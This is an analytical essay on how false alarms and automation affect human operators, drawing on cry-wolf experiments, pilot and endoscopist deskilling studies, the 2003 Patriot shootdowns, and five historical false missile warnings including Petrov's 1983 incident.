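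False alarms can also affect what people do between alarms. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means not checking for problems while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds falsely but never misses a problem, its user should check every alarm but have no need to monitor between them.

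Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students and described the experiment in a 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, before publishing it the following year. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with a faulty alarm knew which kind of error to expect.

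| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at telling failures from normal readings (*d′*; higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with the alarm system when it was wrong | – | – | 35% | 5% |

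The students who heard many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true one as those with a perfect alarm, probably because they were checking the gauge first. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but they also reported a failure after 35% of the false ones. They therefore showed a cry-wolf effect and also made errors of commission, and they judged the gauge less accurately than students who had no alarm.

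The students whose alarm missed failures reacted quickly when it did sound. They also caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge.

False alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well. Students in the false-alarm group had an alarm that never missed a failure, yet they did worse with the joystick than students with a perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. But this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students who glanced at the gauge early might have been preparing for an almost certain alarm. Dixon and colleagues considered this too, and noted that any early glances had not made the students' decisions faster.

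Other experiments partly support them. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked as they flew simulated drones. Participants looked more at the raw data when false alarms were frequent, although the experiment was too small to be conclusive. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. However, participants distinguished between the two kinds of error when they rated their own confidence, so they may have understood the alarm better than their behaviour suggested.

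It is less certain that false alarms do more damage overall than misses. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) found no general difference between their effects on speed or accuracy.

Lower reliance could help in a missile command post. An officer who does not trust the alarm to sound for every attack will keep looking at the sensor data, and might notice an attack that the computer has missed. But the officer would have less attention for everything else, including the phone calls that would follow a serious warning.

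### What missile-warning crews see

Hart and Goldwater break down their counts of conferences by year. The daily and weekly rates below follow from their totals.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 (about 4 a day) | 2,159 (about 12 a day) |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 (3 every two weeks) | 69 (2 or 3 a week) |
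| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Each routine conference followed a real detection or a change in how the sensors were set up, so the conferences were not false alarms in the ordinary sense. Crews would have learned that the sensors worked and that almost everything they picked up was harmless.

The number of threat assessment conferences in other years is less certain. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978), the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, described a seven-minute conference that a computer mistake had caused in June 1978. He called it the third that year, but the figures Barrett and colleagues use never exceed two a year. Odom may have counted differently, or their figures may be incomplete.

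At least one official thought that all this practice in dismissing signals had made people complacent. In November 1979 Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Shulman was judging from outside the command posts, however. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought that month's warning very probably false almost from the start. They may have had good evidence for this, or they may have assumed it because earlier warnings had been false.

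Other records suggest that crews were still paying attention. The threat assessment conference of March 1980 began with Soviet launches that Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, described as "not unusual", but the crews noticed the possible path of one missile, which someone dismissing launches out of habit would probably have missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD also routinely used the display conference procedure for foreign launches, so crews had regular practice with real signals.

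Crews may also have learned to discount phrases such as "high confidence". *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a 4 a.m. call in which NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". A few weeks earlier, a radar had reported another track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. Confidence that a radar is tracking something is different from confidence that the object is a missile. A listener who has heard the phrase used for harmless objects might give it too little weight in a real attack.

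Odom still found that call "a very chilling experience", even though the White House system alerted him two or three times a year.

Watch officers took part in several conferences a day, while no president had ever joined a missile attack conference. The officers were therefore at more risk of dismissing a true warning out of habit. A president hearing a first alarm would have no experience of false ones and might take it too seriously. Officers briefing the president could help by saying how many similar reports they had seen and what those turned out to be.

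The existing records cannot be used to measure how much harm disbelief would do in an attack, because an officer who dismissed every report of an attack without checking would so far have been right as often as one who checked them all.

### Learning from false alarms, and having fewer of them

False alarms also reveal faults that might otherwise stay hidden until a crisis. To test its communication lines, NORAD used to send the other command posts a constant message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of those zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display that let its own officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts.

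Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any sign of an attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This check resembles what worked for Manzey's participants, who ignored fewer alarms when they could check them. But the comparison takes time, and Hart and Goldwater stress that bombers have very few minutes to escape an attack.

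They also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. This would be a cry-wolf effect that developed within minutes. Officers who had just traced a false report to a computer fault might blame the same fault for the next report, even if the missiles were real. Repairing the fault afterwards would not remove that danger, so crews need exercises in which a true warning follows a false one.

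A more obvious remedy is to raise the alarm threshold. Onnasch and colleagues explain that engineers usually set it low because missing a dangerous event tends to be worse than a false alarm. Suppose a higher threshold cut the invented sensor's false alarms from one or two a year to one in about six years, but also cut the share of attacks it caught from 99% to 90%. At the lower base rate, an alarm would then mean an 8% chance of attack instead of 1%, so officers would have more reason to believe it, but the sensor would miss ten times as many attacks.

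People can make up for some of those misses. Onnasch and colleagues gave students alarms that missed between 6% and 31% of critical events, and every group still monitored better than students without an alarm. Students with the least reliable alarm, though, had to watch the gauges more and did relatively worse on another task. Missile-warning officers could compensate this way only if their screens still showed the weak signals that the computer had rejected. They would also get less practice, since many would finish a posting without handling a single alarm.

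Reliability figures from this research can mislead if applied to missile warning. Onnasch and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in which people did worse with an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid. The original invented sensor would be well above that threshold, since it is right in nearly every half-hour window. But an officer learns from its alarms, and at the lower base rate almost all of those are false.

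The US series of conferences avoided part of the problem by making a warning pass several thresholds before it reached senior leaders. This let the sensors stay sensitive without alarming those leaders every week, but duty officers still had about twelve routine conferences a day in early 1980 and had to treat each one as if it might be a real threat.

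## What operators lose when automation does the watching

Missile-warning officers who rarely handle an alarm get little practice at judging one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal but is out of practice because the machine has been doing the work.

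People who supervise automation and no longer do the task themselves lose awareness and skill, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Attention fails first. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

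Operators who only monitor also know less about what the system is doing now. People who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. An officer who started following the situation only when the alarm sounded could use up much of the missile's flight time catching up, although a missile-warning display may be easier to take in than a chemical plant.

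Skill fades over months or years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned how.

### When people have to take over

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. When the system failed, poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, since people take in less when they are given an answer than when they work it out. The amount of control participants kept made a large difference. A laboratory session is too short to erode a long-practised skill, so this experiment is evidence only about awareness.

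In slides from 2000, Endsley distinguished noticing that a system has failed from understanding the system's state. An alarm that monitors the missile warning system could help an officer notice a fault, but the officer would still have to work out whether any missiles were coming.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from software that only filters information to software that chooses and carries out an action. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51, from 16 studies) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from 9 studies). Operators' awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation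 (−0.29, from 11 studies).

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the more advanced automation also chose the action instead of only analysing the information, with correlations of 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after it failed. But judging by the results for each study, only two of those six tested a failure, and members of Onnasch's team ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways nobody can foresee.

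Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about letting nuclear decision-support software recommend a response. Officers would probably be better able to take over if the software only combined satellite and radar data.

### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Their skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, although few practised these skills without any aids.

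The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. None still practised navigating with the older radio equipment, and only one used it to fly the whole test route without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Most could still operate the equipment. The serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, check the aircraft's position and work out the next step.

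Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such faults.

| Pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter wrong | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
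| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but about a third did not look at the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. Looking at a second source therefore did not guarantee a correct response in time.

The experiment had no comparison group, and nobody had tested the pilots before they used automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. They were also flying to an unfamiliar airport with a co-pilot who had been told not to offer advice. An earlier study by Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) makes skill loss more plausible. Pilots who stopped flying for four months largely kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

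Hand-eye skills may fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine control. But losing thinking skills is the greater concern for warning crews, who mostly interpret data.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in doctors at work. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. The date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

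The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

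Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, perhaps partly because those starting rates were high by chance. There was no comparison clinic without the AI.

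With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it in the same months but no higher than before the AI was introduced. If the AI was helping, something else was probably lowering the detection rate, such as a change in the patients, a heavier workload or less careful searching by the doctors.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that people this experienced were unlikely to change much in that time. They use this to dismiss other influences over time, but it also counts against lost skill as the explanation. A change in attention seems more likely, and an experiment they cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues said it was meant to generate hypotheses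 and called for proper trials.

### Whether automation frees people to think

In one of those letters, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have redirected their attention instead of simply losing skill. A doctor who lets the AI search each frame can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift need not do harm as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

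The study did not measure those other parts of the work, so they may have improved. But exposing more of the lining should have helped doctors find more adenomas, and they found no more than before, even with the AI on.

Bainbridge describes an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse (1981) that better supports the argument. Pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during an aircraft emergency, presumably because they no longer had to control the aircraft from moment to moment. In abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was probably handling, they planned in less depth. Automation may therefore help people think about a problem they know they still have to solve.

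Casner's pilots often spent the time that the navigation computer freed up thinking about something other than the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Habitual daydreaming may have weakened their skills, or less careful pilots may have both daydreamed more and made more errors. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the aid did not improve the students' joystick control. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on drivers as mixed, with only some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

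The time automation saves improves judgment only if people spend it on the problem. A warning officer who no longer has to find the missile signal could work out when each radar should detect the missile, but commanders would have to make that part of the job.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects missiles and aircraft by radar, identifies them and guides interceptors towards them. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but an operator has to order each engagement.

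During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile defence system misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target. Patriot operators can check a target's position, speed and electronic emissions, and whether it answers a coded signal that friendly aircraft should recognise. But in its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic mode the default and warned that operators facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide.

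In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. Critics said crew training consisted of "rote drills" and neglected high-level judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

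These crews may never have learned to question the system's identifications, in which case they had no skill to lose. Better training alone might not have saved the aircraft, since the displays and software were also at fault. The US Navy trains crews of its similar Aegis system to identify radar tracks themselves, even when the system is in an automatic mode, but this did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown.

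Patriot crews also had a reason to hurry that warning officers do not, because a crew that hesitates may die if the target is a real missile. A warning officer who takes another 30 seconds mainly leaves the president less time to decide. Warning crews therefore have time for a brief check, if they know how to make one.

### Practice that warning crews would need

Little is public about what today's warning screens show. If officers can still see the raw sensor data as well as NORAD's processed version, they can compare the two, as officers did when they caught the June 1980 chip fault. This check takes little skill, but it would miss an error in the sensor itself, because both feeds would contain it.

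To judge the sensor, an officer would need to tell a missile's heat signal from sunlight on cloud, and to calculate when a radar should detect a missile from the reported launch point. Petrov could draw on this sort of technical knowledge in 1983. The calculation resembles the navigation that the pilots in Casner's study found hard, so officers would probably need to practise it often, even if they had once learned it well.

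Officers could practise on recordings of real launches, which are plentiful and can be used without delaying live warnings. They would study the raw data, commit to an assessment, and only then see the computer's answer and what the object turned out to be. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule work with the AI off and measure performance with and without it separately. Warning centres could also measure the two separately, because officers who can no longer judge the data alone may still score well with the computer's help.

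Crews can practise for a nuclear attack only in simulations, and Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore recommends using simulators to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses. Casner's results weakly support this. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures in the study no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

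If every drill ends in an attack, crews will mainly learn to report one quickly. Drills should also include false alarms, partial sensor failures and cases where the evidence never becomes clear, without telling the crew in advance which to expect. They should include the simulated machine failures that Burga recommends as well. Bainbridge warns against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

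## False missile warnings since 1960 and why operators doubted them

Five false missile warnings are well enough known to compare. They were caused by an echo from the Moon, test data in a live computer, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds and a Norwegian research rocket. Historians can use declassified memoranda for the American cases of 1979 and 1980. There is almost no documentary evidence for the Soviet and Russian cases, as Podvig notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), and most of what we know about them comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

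### The Moon over Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon rising over Norway and indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9%, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A rising moon* puts the number of missiles in the dozens.

A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 3,000 kilometres away takes about 0.02 seconds, while one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar sends more pulses before the Moon's echo returns, its computer can match that echo to a later pulse and place the Moon far too close.

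The computer had no information about Soviet intentions, so the 99.9% figure probably described how well the radar echoes matched its model of a missile. If nobody had programmed it to account for echoes from the Moon, even a near-perfect match was weak evidence of an attack.

NORAD could not check the report against a different kind of sensor, because infrared warning satellites came into use only about a decade later. In the usual account, officers doubted the warning because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. It is unclear how long they took to reject it.

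### Test data on four sets of screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as an unmistakable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern looked realistic because it came from simulation test data that had got into NORAD's live computer system.

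The same warning appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its alternate command centre because NORAD's system passed such warnings on automatically. This agreement seemed to rule out a local fault, even though all four sites were showing a warning from one source.

The satellites and radars had detected nothing, which officers could see by checking the sensor data. By their own account, NORAD's officers suspected an error almost from the start, but they took about eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. In Blair's schedule for a real attack, that would leave about one minute before the president's briefing.

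People further down the chain of command had less information. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch. Crews in underground launch centres had no satellite data to compare with the warning, even if they doubted it.

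### A faulty chip and 33 minutes of contradiction, June 1980

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened after a 47-cent chip failed in June 1980. The times given in those documents do not always agree.

False missile counts first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for about six seconds. At around the same time, the alternate command centre's display showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Early on 3 June, the false numbers came back and kept changing.

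| Washington time, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
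| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

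Duty officers had good reasons to doubt the displays. Direct data from the sensors showed no attack, and the displayed number of missiles kept jumping. Shortly after the first conference began, a display showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had "already impacted", although the Pentagon was undamaged. NORAD rejected the warning within three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater report that by the second conference everyone was convinced the data were wrong, and that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure all command posts knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project considers this account far too generous and sees no good reason for either conference. It suggests that officers followed their checklists because no step covered a system they did not trust.

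The alert to the bomber crews is easier to defend as a minor, reversible precaution. That defence is weaker for 6 June, when the error recurred after NORAD had returned its computers to their earlier configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command's display showed about 2,000 missiles, and two minutes later the command again sent its crews to their aircraft. NORAD said "no" within four minutes of the first false reading, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

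Officers can disbelieve a warning and still carry out the steps it triggers. An experiment that counted only actions would record this as an error of commission, even if the officers had judged the evidence correctly.

One of these alarms probably produced the best-known story of the period. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) dates the call to November 1979. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project links it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the displays that night showed 200 and then 220 missiles at about the time Gates gave.

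Time reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead again, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data. Everything US forces did in June was reversible, but Brown could not know what a president would do.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, at Serpukhov-15 near Moscow, on the night of 26 September 1983. The system, called Oko, was meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning instead of about 15. It had formally entered service only nine months earlier, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

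Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and software engineer, knew the system unusually well. He was deputy head of the department that wrote its detection algorithms, and he spent most of his time refining them. He was also proud of it, and called the posting "beyond my wildest dreams" in a 2016 interview quoted in WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A second alarm followed a minute later, then three more, and the computer changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov, and he ordered them over the intercom to sit down and get on with their work.

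The cause was probably sunlight. Oko's satellites watched American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb the background light. Forden and colleagues worked out that the Sun, one satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana were almost exactly in line that night. High clouds could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which is compatible with this explanation.

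If Forden and colleagues are right, the number of alarms rose because sunlight reflected off one cloud after another. In that case, all five alarms had the same cause, and the later ones should have done little to make anyone more confident in the first.

#### What made Petrov doubt the alarm

Petrov most often cited the number of missiles as his reason for doubting the warning. He expected an American first strike to be massive, and five missiles could not disarm the Soviet Union. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. Despite the tension between the two countries that autumn, he thought an attack without warning was unlikely.

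He also distrusted the alert because it had passed so many checks. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 before the computer confirmed it, and that he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances. South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* instead presents the checks as evidence of an attack, saying that more than 30 confirmed it. All the checks used data from the same satellite, so a reflection that looked enough like a missile could have passed every one, though someone who did not know the software might well have found thirty confirmations convincing.

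Not everything pointed towards an error. Podvig reports that the crew inspected the equipment and the software and found no malfunction.

The crew also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensor and saw no missiles. This was probably the best evidence Petrov had. It was a check on the algorithm's interpretation of the image, but not on the sensor, which supplied both the picture and the alarm. According to Petrov, the rules gave the visual observers only a supporting role and required the duty officer to decide from the computer's output.

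Petrov was also influenced by the lack of confirmation from ground radars, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, according to *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview published in the Los Angeles Times. But Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' notice, so in the first half of a 30-minute flight they would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The South China Morning Post reports that he had less than ten minutes to assess the alarm. If that is right, the lack of radar confirmation was not yet evidence for or against an attack when he made his report.

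Petrov may have given it weight anyway, or he may have added it to his reasons later. Most of these interviews took place decades after the event, and small details vary. For example, he told one newspaper that he was "not sweating" and another that he was "drenched in sweat". The pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered cues that had never appeared, even though they had just finished the flights they were describing.

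In both the BBC and the Associated Press interviews, Stanislav Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and he said he had never been absolutely sure it was false. He felt relief only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived.

#### What he reported

Accounts differ on whether Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC article first says he decided not to report it, then says he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered calls asking him for more information.

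Podvig concludes that the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment came afterward. This would reconcile most of the accounts, since Petrov could not have hidden the alarm but could refuse to confirm it. When he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain, he presumably meant a report confirming the attack.

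His superiors therefore had a machine's warning and an officer's statement that it was false, but they apparently did not know that the officer was only half sure. If he had told them, they would have had a stronger reason to watch the radars closely, though they might also have been more tempted to put their forces on higher alert.

#### How near the Soviet Union came to launching

The BBC article describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Blair argued that Soviet leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated if told of an attack.

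Podvig disagrees, writing in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that the alarm had to pass from Petrov's division through the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff before any decision. He is certain that one of these three would have recognised the alarm as false. If none had, the most the leadership could have done was issue a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible for a launch order to reach the missiles. Under Soviet procedure, the leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

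Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russian nuclear forces, also played down the danger. He told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for radar evidence. He and Podvig agree that a satellite warning alone would not have led to a launch, but they differ on what further evidence the leaders would have required.

Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, first made the incident public in a 1993 memoir. Podvig uses the memoir as a source on the commission that investigated the alarm and reported to the minister of defence. The commission suggests that this false alarm was more serious than most, but a serious fault in the satellite system would explain the investigation just as well as a near-launch would.

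Votintsev and Petrov gave different accounts of the aftermath. Votintsev said that the army duly noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov said that Votintsev at first promised him a reward, but that he was instead reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He said he believed the investigators had wanted a scapegoat. An officer who expected a similar reprimand would have had a reason to confirm the next alarm and leave the responsibility to others.

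Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed than the other accounts, and earlier alarms support it. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East tried to impress a visiting official by running a training program that simulated a missile attack from China. The commander had not told superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

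But procedures show only what the leaders planned to do. Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His earlier article, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), points out that assessment has to be almost automatic when time is so short, which leaves little or no chance to correct a false alarm.

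Nuclear war was therefore unlikely that night, and others besides Petrov could have prevented it. His report still made a preliminary command less likely, and without that command Soviet forces could not have carried out a launch order.

### A Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. The Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected it and, by all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

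In this case the radar had correctly detected a rocket in flight. The Russians could have identified it from Norway's advance notice, but that notice probably never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previous one from the same site, so the operators' experience of earlier launches would not have helped much.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal, to consult his military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this account, and no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. A Russian news agency also reported that missile defences had shot down the rocket, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences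 in the region.

Podvig does not name any officer who doubted the alarm, and it is unclear how long the uncertainty lasted. No account describes Yeltsin issuing a preliminary command. The case is good evidence that a warning to one part of a government may not reach the people who need it, but very weak evidence of how a president decides under pressure.

### Which explanations fit all five cases

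| Possible source of doubt | Moon, 1960 | Test data, 1979 | Chip, 1980 | Petrov, 1983 | Rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's faults | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, after the first errors | Yes | Probably |
| A picture of what a real attack would look like | Suggested an attack | Suggested an attack | Suggested an error | Suggested an error | Mixed |
| Silence from a second sensor | None available | Yes | Yes | Same satellite's picture; radar too early | Probably uninformative |
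| Political context | Suggested an error | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed | Suggested an error |
| Permission to doubt | Yes, at NORAD | Yes, at NORAD | Yes, but alerts continued | Limited | Unclear |
| Temperament | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Petrov's own explanation | Unclear |

According to Podvig, Soviet operators widely considered their warning systems unreliable and tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. This distrust helped in 1983, but engineers would remove that protection by improving the system. General distrust would also make a true warning harder to believe. Knowledge of a particular weakness is more useful. An officer who knows that low sunlight can fool the satellite has a reason to doubt an alarm at dawn that doesn't apply at noon.

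By the second alarm in June 1980, the command posts knew that a fault was producing false numbers, but Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to their aircraft.

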